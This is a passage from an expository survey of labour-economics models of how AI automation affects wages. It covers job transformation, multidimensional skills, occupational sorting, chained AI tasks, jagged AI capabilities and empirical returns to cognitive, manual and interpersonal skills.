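| Ben | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Dev | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Log pay here leaves out the common term $\mu$ and temporary shocks. Ben has the highest average skill of the three, but he earns no more than the others because his weakest task takes up the most time. Ana has the lowest average skill, but her fit makes up the difference.

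### When software takes over drafting

Once software does the drafting, lawyers spend half their time with clients and half checking citations. Call the automated task $*$. Each remaining task's new share is $a'_\tau = a_\tau/(1 - a_*)$, and subtracting the old wage equation from the new one gives

$$\Delta w_i = \Delta\mu + a_*\left(\sum_{\tau \neq *} a'_\tau s_{i\tau} - s_{i*}\right)$$

apart from any change in the temporary shock. Freund and Mann call the second term the job-transformation effect. It is the automated task's share of working time, multiplied by the difference between the worker's skill in the remaining tasks and her skill in the automated one. For the three lawyers it is:

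- Ana: $0.4 \times (0.25 - 1.5) = -0.5$
- Ben: $0.4 \times (1.25 - 0) = +0.5$
- Dev: $0.4 \times (0.75 - 0.75) = 0$

In percentages, Ana's pay falls by 39 percent and Ben's rises by 65 percent, before any effect on the occupation as a whole. The changes are this large because the example gives the lawyers very uneven skills. If software reduced drafting only from 40 to 20 percent of the week, each change would be half as large in log points.

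The occupation-wide effect $\Delta\mu$ adds the same amount to everyone's log pay. It is higher if the software is more productive or cheaper to rent. If it is −0.2, Ana loses 0.7 log points, Ben gains 0.3 and Dev loses 0.2. If it is +0.5, none of them earns less than before, but Ana is still one log point behind Ben. In their 2025 paper, Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed, which removes one reason why $\Delta\mu$ might be negative. In their 2026 slides, they let these prices change, so cheaper legal work can reduce every lawyer's pay.

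Ana's loss also depends on how firms decide to automate. To keep the model manageable, the 2025 paper assumes that the decision to automate a task is the same for all workers and occupations. But if the price of legal work is fixed, a firm that let Ana keep drafting by hand could afford to pay her as much as before. Her pay falls only if her firm has to use the software however well she drafts, or if the software's spread makes legal work cheaper. The prediction that Ben pulls ahead of her is safer, because his pay rises with the software even if hers doesn't change.

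If every occupation consists of one task, the job-transformation term disappears, and automation changes the pay of everyone who stays in an occupation by the same percentage, as it did for the hunters. For Ana's and Ben's pay to change by different percentages while they both remain lawyers, workers must have several skills and the job must combine several tasks.

### When one number sets every skill

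The wage equation can also represent a single skill scale. One number $\theta$ then sets all of a lawyer's skills, with a multiplier for each task. The time shares are the same as before.

| Log skill in drafting, clients, checking | Log pay before | Log pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta,\ \theta,\ \theta$ | $\theta$ | $\theta$ | $0$ |
| $1.5\theta,\ 0.5\theta,\ 0.5\theta$ | $0.9\theta$ | $0.5\theta$ | $-0.4\theta$ |
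| $0,\ \theta,\ \theta$ | $0.6\theta$ | $\theta$ | $+0.4\theta$ |

With equal multipliers, a better lawyer is better at every task to the same degree, so automating drafting doesn't change anyone's relative pay. With multipliers of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, lawyers differ most at drafting, so automating it removes much of the best lawyers' advantage. The gap in log pay between two lawyers one unit of $\theta$ apart falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With multipliers of 0, 1 and 1, everyone drafts equally well, and automating drafting leaves more time for the work at which the best lawyers excel. The gap between the same two lawyers grows from 0.6 to 1.

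A single scale can therefore produce large differences within an occupation, but not the difference between Ana and Ben. In every row, log pay before automation rises with $\theta$, so lawyers who earned the same had the same $\theta$, and their pay changes by the same amount. This also holds for other multipliers, as long as lawyers with a higher $\theta$ earned more before automation. Workers with the same job and the same pay can see different changes only if at least two skills vary separately.

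This comparison applies to underlying pay, without the temporary shock $\varepsilon_i$. In the last row, for example, one lawyer might have a $\theta$ of 1 and no temporary shock, while another has a $\theta$ of 0.5 and a shock that adds 0.3 to log pay. Both have log pay of 0.6, but automation raises the first lawyer's underlying pay by 0.4 and the second's by 0.2. The pay of two people with the same salary this year can therefore diverge even if one number describes all their skills. To rule out temporary shocks as the cause, a researcher would need several years of pay records or a direct measure of skill.

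### Who leaves and who moves in

Workers in Freund and Mann's model choose occupations as Roy's hunters do, but personal preferences also matter, so a small difference in pay does not move everyone. Whether Ana leaves law depends on what her skills are worth elsewhere. Suppose she could earn 0.5 as a teacher, on the same log scale, and would now earn 0.25 as a lawyer. She switches, and loses 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she would have lost by staying.

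Her best alternative may be a job that relies on the same strength. As a technical writer, she would have spent 60 percent of her time drafting and 40 percent checking, and earned 0.6, including a lower occupation term of −0.4. Software that drafts contracts may well draft manuals too, which would reduce her pay as a writer to −0.15. Without the offer from the school, she stays in law and earns 0.25. In their slides, Freund and Mann call such people "trapped", because the same technology has lowered their pay in the jobs they would be most likely to move to. Workers who stay in an exposed job may therefore still have been harmed.

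Automation can also open an occupation to people who were bad at the automated task. Mona is a mediator who works only with clients and earns 0.75. Her log skills are −1 at drafting, 1.5 with clients and 0.5 at checking. As a lawyer she would have earned only 0.2 because she drafts badly. Once drafting is automated, she would earn 1.0 as a lawyer, so she moves into law and gains 0.25. Freund and Mann describe this as the removal of a skill barrier. Their model has no licences, retraining costs or other obstacles to switching, and it keeps each worker's skills fixed for life. In reality, Mona would need a law degree first, and Ana might get better with clients over time.

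Moves like these make an occupation's average pay misleading. If Ana leaves to teach and Mona takes her place, the average log pay of lawyers rises from 0.75 to 1.0. But the average for the original lawyers, Ana, Ben and Dev, rises only from 0.75 to 0.83, and Ana is worse off. Freund and Mann use "re-sorting" for the part of the change in an occupation's average pay that comes from people entering and leaving.

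They also separate out a selection effect, which follows directly from Roy. People who draft well tend to choose jobs with a lot of drafting, so they are more common in those jobs than in the workforce as a whole. The more time workers in an occupation spend on the automated task, the more likely they are to resemble Ana, and the worse they do on average. Average pay in an exposed occupation can therefore rise even though most of the people who worked in it before automation lose.

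Freund and Mann's 2025 model leaves out the ripple effects that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. It fixes the price of what each occupation produces, so any number of displaced lawyers could become teachers without lowering teachers' pay. Forecasting where displaced workers end up requires both the individual skills in Freund and Mann's model and the competition for tasks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

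### How the predictions differ

| | Single-scale model | Many-skill model |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Workers whose rank is close to the machine's, or who have no simpler task to move to | People whose main strength is the automated task, at any level of pay, and those who compete with them for other work |
| Who gains | Workers far from the machine's rank, or the least knowledgeable if AI only assists | People who are better at the remaining tasks, and outsiders whom the automated task kept out |
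| Spread within an occupation | Pay gaps widen or narrow, but equal earners fare alike | Equal earners can diverge, even if average pay does not change |
| Where the displaced go | To the next simpler or more complex tasks | To jobs that use their other skills, at higher or lower pay, or nowhere if those jobs have lost the same task |

The prediction about equal earners is the clearest test. If one scale is enough, knowing how well a lawyer drafts adds nothing to the forecast once we know her underlying pay and occupation. A many-skill model is harder to refute because, with enough separate skills, a researcher can explain almost any pattern of gains and losses afterwards. The model can be tested only if the researcher estimates the skills before the technology arrives. Freund and Mann try to infer these skills from workers' earlier careers.

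### When neighbouring tasks go to AI together

Task models usually assume that firms assign each task separately to whoever does it most cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this rule can fail when work consists of steps in a fixed order. In what they call a chain, a firm can let AI run several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. The person has to try again whenever the AI fails, so a low success rate means more time spent.

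Their example has three steps. The figures are units of a person's time.

| Step | Done by hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 units of time. If AI runs all three as a chain, each attempt takes 4 units, because the person only has to check the result of step 3. The whole chain succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9$, or about 26 percent, so the expected time is 15.6 units. In the chain, AI does step 2, even though a person would do it in about half the time AI would need for that step alone.

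Step 2 goes to AI because a person doing it would interrupt the chain, and the firm would then have to pay for step 1 separately. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would not be worthwhile, since it would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for doing step 2 by hand. The calculation assumes that the person recognises every failure and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The saving would be smaller if every extra step added to the checking time.

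The order of steps in a job also affects how much AI saves. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues has an example in which each step takes 5 units by hand or 1 unit per AI attempt. AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps and succeeds one time in ten at the hard half. For a job with ten such steps, the best plan takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy ones come first, because one check covers all five easy steps. An exposure score that measures the share of steps suitable for AI would be the same for both orders.

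Data on AI use fit this argument. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI occur in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce, and that similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps do too. The study used a language model to order the tasks in each occupation, but business processes documented by practitioners show the same clustering. Neighbouring steps may also share features that suit AI and that exposure ratings miss, so the clustering does not prove chaining.

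The danger for a pay forecast is a wrong list of automated tasks. Suppose lawyers are better than software at checking citations, but the firm has software do it anyway because checking comes between drafting and formatting. Lawyers then spend nearly all their time with clients. The forecasts for Ana, Ben and Dev don't change, because each is as good with clients as at checking. Faye's forecast does change, because her log skills are 0 at drafting, 0.25 with clients and 2.25 at checking. She also started with log pay of 0.75. If software takes over only the drafting, she gains 0.5, as Ben does. If it takes over the checking as well, she loses 0.5, as Ana does.

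Demirer and colleagues do not predict which lawyers lose. Their short-run model has one type of worker, and their result about comparative advantage compares ways of doing a step and the steps next to it while the rest of the workflow stays fixed. In the long run, they also let firms change which steps belong to which job, and find that AI could make jobs broader or narrower. Freund and Mann take the bundle of tasks in each occupation as given. If the firm kept checking as a human task but made it a separate job, Faye could do only checking, and her weakness with clients would no longer reduce her pay.

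## Whether AI's abilities follow the human order of difficulty

The forecasts for Ana, Ben and Faye all start from a list of tasks that software takes over. In a single-scale model, that list can follow from the machine's place on the human scale. In the knowledge hierarchy, an AI solves exactly the problems that a person of the same rank can solve. Assignment models require only that tasks that are equally complex for people suit the machine equally well.

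The hierarchy's assumption fails if AI is more reliable at something few people can do than at something most people can do. The weaker assumption fails if AI is good at one task and bad at another that people find just as hard.

### Research mathematics and everyday computer work

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance jobs. Freelancers do jobs like these for a living, whereas no mathematician had been able to prove the hypothesis. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the proof is a single success reached with a mathematician's guidance, and 41.3 percent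 is a success rate over many projects.

Comparing two scores for the same model is fairer. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, and 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Most office workers use a computer all day, and hardly any could solve those problems. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI has a single place on the human scale.

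The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Some uneven results fit a single skill scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents succeed without help at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models for users. Writing that code is probably harder for people too, so a single scale would predict a gap.

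The size of the gap between the two kinds of work is more of a problem. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The success rate therefore fell 11 points when the human time doubled, while it differed by 54 points between the two kinds of work. Still, the coding tasks may also have been longer, and the figures cover only work that researchers chose to give the agents.

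### What a general factor measures

The best evidence for a single scale comes from comparing AI models with each other. Psychologists developed factor analysis for intelligence tests, to look for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one of these quantities, called a general factor, explains most of the variation in scores, a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

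AI models come closer to a single scale of ability than people do, measured by how much of the variation in their test scores one factor explains. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 configurations of AI models (each a model at one effort setting) on the same twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a factor of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90 percent for five benchmarks and 19 models, compared with a typical 40 to 60 percent in tests of people.

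The number of factors depends on the method and the choice of tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews an earlier study in which the largest of three factors explained only 33 percent of the shared variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models.

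Newer models are better at nearly everything, so release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. Removing the time trend lowered the factor's share to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the true change could be zero. Zhu also predicted scores on each work benchmark from scores on the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained only slightly more, 81 percent. The advantage of three factors disappeared with some other statistical methods, which predicted less well overall.

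That little can matter to an employer choosing between two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores from an index by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the overall index. But on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). AI models therefore also differ horizontally, at least on work that benchmarks don't cover.

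Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons why AI performance on benchmarks differs from performance on real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. A factor analysis of benchmarks can't detect unevenness in abilities that no benchmark measures.

For job forecasts, there is a more basic difficulty. Here are invented scores for three models.

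| Model | Research mathematics | Everyday computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 70 | 50 |
| Newest | 90 | 70 |

One factor explains all the variation between these models, because each scores 20 points higher than the last on both tests. Yet all three do better on the mathematics test, which people find harder. Zhu's analysis could not detect this because it rescales every benchmark to have an average of zero, which removes the information about which benchmark is harder. A general factor shows that AI models rank in much the same order on different tests, but not that the tasks people find hard are also hard for AI.

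### Rising tides and crashing waves

To compare AI's order of difficulty with the human one, researchers need a measure of how hard each task is for people. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) use the time a task takes a person. They drew 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. People with experience of the work rated the results more than 60,000 times. In 60 percent of cases, they judged the result good enough to use without edits.

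The two images in the title describe two ways in which AI might improve. In a crashing wave, AI succeeds at nearly everything up to some length and fails at nearly everything longer, and each new model pushes the cut-off further out. In a rising tide, success depends only weakly on length and improves a little everywhere. The statistical model behind the comparison is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

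where $p$ is the chance of success, $T$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ is the slope. A strongly negative $\beta$ means a crashing wave.

Mertens and colleagues estimate the slope $\beta$ at −0.27. At that slope, if AI succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time, it succeeds about 53 percent of the time at a task that takes ten times as long. In data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models mainly on software and research tasks, the slope is −1.08, which would lower the rate from 60 percent to 34 percent. Errors in the estimated times could flatten the slope, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain this difference. A more likely reason is that METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, while much office work does not.

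Success also rose at about the same pace for short and long tasks. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 to over 70 percent. In the March 2026 version of the study, which covered just over 3,000 tasks, Mertens and colleagues had already found broad gains and little sign of sudden surges on narrow sets of tasks.

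This supports one part of the single-scale picture and undermines another. Broad gains mean that a forecaster can reasonably track AI's progress with one number. But an AI with a fixed place on the human scale would produce a crashing wave, since it would solve everything below its rank and nothing above. With a slope this flat, the models fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so human time says little about which tasks they can do. (Time is only a rough measure of difficulty. Typing up a long interview takes all day but isn't hard.)

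AI's success rates across kinds of work seem to follow the human order of difficulty more closely. They are lowest in law, at 49.8 percent, and 55 or 56 percent in science, engineering, computing, finance and management. They are highest in repair work, at 69.0 percent, and nearly as high in construction, production and healthcare support. AI does worse in fields that require more schooling, with exceptions such as doctors and nurses, whose tasks have a success rate of 65 percent. This pattern gives some support to forecasts that use a single skill scale.

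However, the study by Mertens and colleagues covers only the part of each job that AI can attempt by writing. In repair work, that might include writing up a fault but not fixing the boiler. The researchers used an AI model to screen out tasks where a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10 percent. They also put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. These choices remove many of the tasks at which AI is worst, so AI's performance is probably more uneven across the whole range of human work than in the study's results.

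### AI with two kinds of knowledge

If AI is ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, a theory needs at least two dimensions of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, extend the knowledge hierarchy in this way. Each problem has a difficulty $(x_1, x_2)$, and somebody working alone solves it only if their knowledge is at least as great as the difficulty in both dimensions. People have knowledge $(h_1, h_2)$ and the AI has $(m_1, m_2)$, with

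$$m_1 > h_1 \quad \text{and} \quad m_2 < h_2$$

so the AI is stronger in the first dimension and weaker in the second. In a law firm, the first might be knowledge of past cases and the second knowledge of what clients need.

Suppose each person has knowledge (0.25, 0.8), the AI has (1, 0.5), and difficulties are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. A person alone solves $0.25 \times 0.8$, or 20 percent of problems, and the AI alone solves 50 percent. The share they can solve together depends on how they communicate.

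Ide and Talamàs call communication additive when a helper can contribute only by solving the whole problem. The team then solves every problem that either member could solve alone. Both members can solve the same $0.25 \times 0.5$, or 12.5 percent, of problems, so the team solves $20 + 50 - 12.5 = 57.5$ percent.

If the AI and the person can each solve part of a problem, with the AI finding the cases and the person working out what the client needs, the team has the higher of their two knowledge levels in each dimension, (1, 0.8), and solves 80 percent of the problems. Ide and Talamàs call this superadditive communication.

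As in their earlier model, an agent's rent equals what it produces alone. Suppose each question takes half a unit of the helper's time. Firms compete for people, so each person ends up in the arrangement where their time is most valuable. The table shows the resulting pay for three versions of the AI.

| AI's knowledge (strong, weak) | Share of problems AI solves alone | Pay with full solutions only | Pay with partial solutions |
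|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 40% | 0.315 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 1.20 |
| 1.0, 0.7 | 70% | 0.445 | 0.67 |

From the first row to the second, the AI improves in the dimension where it was already ahead. Pay rises whether people and machines can pass each other only full solutions or can combine partial ones. Ide and Talamàs prove that this kind of improvement never lowers pay. From the second row to the third, the AI catches up in its weak dimension. Pay then rises if only full solutions can be passed, but falls by almost half if partial ones can be combined.

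With partial solutions, people in this example do best as solvers who help AI workers, and their pay is

$$w = \frac{1}{c} \times \text{chance that a person's help solves a problem the AI could not}$$

where $c$ is the time each question takes. In the second row, the AI fails at 50 percent of problems, and a person's help rescues 30 of those 50. Pay is therefore $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. In the third row, the AI fails at only 30 percent, and help rescues just 10 of those 30, because the AI no longer needs help with most of the problems on which people used to be useful. Pay falls to $2 \times 1/3$.

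With full solutions only, people in this example do the work themselves and ask the AI when they are stuck. They get stuck on 80 percent of problems, and helping them uses 0.4 units of an agent's time. In the second row, a person with this help produces 0.575 and pays 0.2 in rent. In the third, the AI can solve more of the problems it receives, so output rises to 0.725, while rent rises only to 0.28. This gain depends on the AI being far ahead in its strong dimension. If it is only slightly ahead, most of the problems it newly solves are ones people could already solve, and its improvement can lower pay.

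The most jagged AI can therefore be the best for workers. With partial solutions, an AI with knowledge (1, 0) would be useless alone but would raise pay to 1.6 in this example. With full solutions only, pay is highest, at 0.6, when the AI knows everything. Ide and Talamàs prove that the first result holds when people are strong enough in the dimension where AI is weak, and that the second holds when people are weak enough in the dimension where AI is strong.

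The result also differs from that of task models, in which making a machine better at a task has no effect if people remain cheaper at it. In *The Turing Valley*, the AI's weaknesses matter even in work it does, because nobody knows in advance which problems need which knowledge, and the AI gets stuck on some of them.

Nobody has yet established which form of communication is closer to real work. Ide and Talamàs point to studies in which people working with AI do better than people or AI alone, for instance in diagnosing skin cancer. Those studies do not separate problems that one partner could have solved anyway from problems that needed both. The law firm could fit either form. A lawyer combines partial solutions with the AI when she can check and reuse its list of cases, but not when she receives a finished contract that she can only accept or reject.

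Everyone in this model has the same knowledge, so they all earn the same. The model can show whether labour as a whole gains when AI's abilities are more even, but not whether some workers gain more than others. Ide and Talamàs leave inequality between workers to future research.

### AI that supplies what other specialists know

*A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025) assumes that people know different things. In this model, a person either knows the answer to a question or doesn't, and a chatbot can give the answers that somebody has already written down in public. People consult it when it has an answer they don't, so a doctor is more likely to ask it about law, and a lawyer about medicine.

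A fuller version lets people and chatbots work out answers to questions that resemble ones they have seen. Each question is a list of $p$ features, and each feature adds to or subtracts from the answer by an unknown weight. Somebody who has learned the answers to $k$ independent questions (none of which follows from the others) makes an average squared error on new questions of

$$\sigma^2 (p - k)$$

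where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the weights vary. Suppose a field has 10 features, an expert has seen 8 independent questions and a novice has seen 2. Their errors are $2\sigma^2$ and $8\sigma^2$. If a chatbot has seen 9, including everything the two of them know, both can use its answers and make an error of $\sigma^2$. The expert gains a little, the novice gains a lot, and the difference between them disappears.

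The same happens between specialists. If their comparative advantage comes from knowing different things, a chatbot that supplies all of that knowledge reduces the advantage. Cunningham compares this to a poor country catching up with a rich one in models of international trade, and lists three consequences: higher average wages, lower wages for the highest-paid, and less trade. For example, someone who writes a will with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer may be better off, but measured GDP falls because the work now happens at home. These are conjectures for now, since the note is partly unfinished and takes the wage and trade results from the analogy without deriving them.

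If software takes over drafting, the difference between Ana's and Ben's skill with clients matters more. If instead Ana uses a chatbot to learn what Ben knows about handling clients, and Ben uses it to learn what Ana knows about drafting, both differences matter less. The chatbot can supply only knowledge that people have written down, so Ben would still have an advantage from what he knows about a particular client.

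In Cunningham's model, too, AI's order of difficulty differs from the human one. AI does well on questions close to its training data and badly on unusual ones, however hard people find them. That could explain why an AI passes a bar exam and then struggles with a firm's own filing system. It does not explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not in any AI's training data. Cunningham also lists the implication that language models cannot exceed human abilities, which is no longer tenable. The model describes chatbots as sources of existing knowledge, and it fits that use better than it fits AI that makes new discoveries.

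## Statistical evidence on how many kinds of skill workers have

A single general factor explains roughly half of the variation in people's mental test scores. The rest could be measurement error, or it could be separate skills that employers pay for. If it is separate skills, two lawyers with the same overall score may be worth different amounts once software does the drafting. Neither test scores nor pay records are enough on their own to tell which explanation is right. A skill matters for a forecast only if it affects what people earn or which jobs they can do, and test scores alone don't show that.

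### Skills that pay records do not show

People tend to choose work that suits them, so researchers rarely see how well they would do at anything else. For the two hunters and two fishermen from Roy's model, the table gives two possible sets of skills, in dollars a day, that would produce the same pay records.

| Person | Job and pay on record | Several skills (hunting, fishing) | One skill (hunting, fishing) |
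|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | Hunts, $100 | 100, 60 | 100, 100 |
| Rolf | Hunts, $80 | 80, 50 | 80, 80 |
| Sven | Fishes, $90 | 50, 90 | 90, 90 |
| Tess | Fishes, $70 | 40, 70 | 70, 70 |

In the last column, one number describes each person, and people choose between hunting and fishing by taste. The fall in rabbit prices that cost Pia $30 a day would then cost her nothing, because she could earn $100 by fishing instead (as long as the extra fish didn't lower the price of fish). Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the earlier pay records.

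Economists can get around this by testing people's skills before their careers begin, or by following people through several jobs and inferring their skills from the jobs they took and what they earned.

### Tests, careers and job requirements

Most of the American evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has followed a sample of Americans since they were between 14 and 22. Most participants took the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, ten tests that the US military uses to place recruits. The tests cover mathematics and vocabulary as well as car repair, workshop tools and mechanics. Participants also answered questions about their self-esteem, their sociability, and how much control they felt they had over their lives. Interviewers have recorded their jobs and pay ever since.

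Researchers turn these answers into measures of skill in different ways. Althoff and Reichardt average related scores to measure manual, mathematical, technical and verbal skill, and use the questionnaires to measure social skill. In *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2017 draft of an article published in 2020), Lise and Postel-Vinay combine the tests and questionnaires with information on education, health and antisocial behaviour. To separate three skills, they assume that the mathematics score reflects only cognitive skill, the car and workshop score only manual skill, and the self-esteem score only interpersonal skill.

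The measure of interpersonal skill therefore depends heavily on what people think of themselves. In *Dimensions of Skill*, another set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) notes the large amount of work on "non-cognitive" skills and adds, "I still don't know what this means". Sweden has a better measure, at least for men, because psychologists interviewed young men called up for military service and tested their reasoning. Choné (2024) uses Swedish records that link measures of cognitive and non-cognitive skill to people's employers. In the paper's theory, log pay is the sum of a worker's overall quality and an effect of how workers sort across firms. This resembles Freund and Mann's split between average skill and fit.

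Nearly everyone who studies the skills that jobs require uses O*NET. It rates each occupation on 35 skills, using a scale from 1 to 7 with examples for some levels. Level 2 in reading comprehension means being able to follow step-by-step instructions for filling in a form, and level 4 means understanding a manager's email about new personnel policies.

O*NET does not give these ratings for individual tasks, so Althoff and Reichardt had language models fill in its questionnaire for 19,530 tasks. When averaged by occupation, the models' ratings had correlations of 0.79 to 0.93 with O*NET's. The models very likely saw O*NET's ratings in training, which weakens this check. In a better check, two human experts rated tasks within one occupation, economist, and the average of their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the models' ratings.

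### What each skill earns

Lise and Postel-Vinay followed 1,770 men from the NLSY79 for up to 30 years. The table shows how the men's log pay varies with their initial skills and the requirements of their current job. Each figure compares the bottom of a scale with the top, for men with the same schooling, experience, time in the job and other scores.

| Skill | Worker's initial skill | Job's requirement |
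|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.363 | 0.664 |
| Manual | −0.101 | 0.246 |
| Interpersonal | 0.270 | 0.378 |

A job at the top of the cognitive scale pays almost twice as much as one at the bottom, while the pay difference between the top and bottom of the manual scale is 28 percent. But these measures leave much of the variation in pay unexplained. Lecture notes on the same study (Heckman 2021) report that they explained 38 percent of the variation in log pay in a similar regression from a later draft.

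The regression that gives the negative figure for manual skill compares men in jobs with equal manual requirements, so it leaves out whatever they gained by getting into such a job. The figure therefore doesn't show that manual skill lowers pay. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's full model, the estimated effect of manual skill on a worker's general efficiency is also negative, but smaller than its standard error. Althoff and Reichardt, using the same survey, find a positive return to manual skill. They estimate that a worker with 10 percent more mathematical skill is about 8 percent more productive at every task. The figure is 5 percent for social skill, between 3 and 4 percent for verbal and manual skill, and 2 percent for technical skill.

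Prada and Urzúa (2014) also find that employers reward mechanical ability. Unlike cognitive and socio-emotional ability, mechanical ability makes people less likely to attend a four-year college. People with high mechanical ability and low levels of the other two have a higher expected hourly wage if they don't attend. A model that ranks workers by education would place these people near the bottom, wrongly treating their decision to skip college as a lack of skill.

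However, separate returns don't prove that the skills are separate. If the mathematics test and the self-esteem questionnaire were two rough measures of the same skill, each would add some information about it, so a regression would give both a positive return. Changes over time are more informative, because the returns to two measures of one skill should rise and fall together.

*Sorting Multidimensional Types* (Lindenlaub 2017) studies how workers with different mixes of cognitive and manual skill match with jobs. Lise and Postel-Vinay report that an earlier version of the study compared two generations of Americans and estimated how much more a skilled worker adds in a demanding job than in an undemanding one. It found that during the 1990s this advantage grew substantially for cognitive skill and shrank for manual skill. According to the 2017 paper, such a shift makes pay more unequal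 between people with different cognitive skill and can also cause wage polarization. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, polarization instead arises when machines take over tasks in the middle of a single scale.

Social skill has gained value too. Deming (2015) finds that since 1980, American jobs with high social requirements have grown relative to others at all levels of pay, and that jobs requiring both social and cognitive skill have had the strongest employment and wage growth. Deming argues that team members trade tasks so that each does what they are relatively good at, and that social skills make this trading easier. For example, Ana can do all the drafting and Ben can handle all the clients only if they coordinate well.

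Education complicates all these estimates, because skills measured in youth affect pay partly through schooling. Someone with a high mathematics score, for example, is more likely to go to university. Comparing people with the same schooling leaves that part out. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, therefore models schooling and pay in sequence to separate the direct return to cognitive skill, social skill and diligence at age 17 from the total return. The table above gives direct returns, which probably understate what cognitive skill is worth over a career.

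### What a poor match costs

If workers have several skills, a person can be overqualified for a job in one respect and underqualified in another. Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, measure this mismatch as the gap between the skills an occupation requires and the worker's abilities for learning them. Moving from the worst-matched tenth of workers to the best-matched tenth can raise annual pay by 11 percent for the rest of a career. Part of the loss from a bad match is permanent, because people learn less during years in the wrong occupation and so earn less in later ones. Guvenen and colleagues attribute mismatch to people not knowing their own abilities at first, whereas Lise and Postel-Vinay attribute it to the difficulty of finding the right job.

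Lise and Postel-Vinay also estimate the loss from mismatch separately for each skill. The next table shows how much of a match's surplus (its value beyond that of unemployment) is lost when worker and job are one standard deviation apart in that skill.

| Skill | Worker falls short | Worker has more than the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 129% | 2% |
| Manual | 15% | 7% |
| Interpersonal | 8% | 3% |

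A loss of 129 percent means that the worker would be better off unemployed. The exact size isn't reliable, because these figures come from the 2017 draft. In Peeples's (2021) slides on the later version, the loss from a cognitive shortfall is more than twice the loss from a cognitive excess, a far smaller difference than in the draft. In both versions, the loss from mismatch is largest for cognitive skill. This helps explain why many workers in the model take the most cognitively demanding job they can manage, even if their manual skills go to waste.

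Althoff and Reichardt use a simpler formula, with the same penalty for every skill. If $h_s$ is the worker's level of skill $s$ and $r_s$ is the level the task requires, a shortfall multiplies productivity by

$$\exp\left(-0.044 \times (r_s - h_s)^2\right)$$

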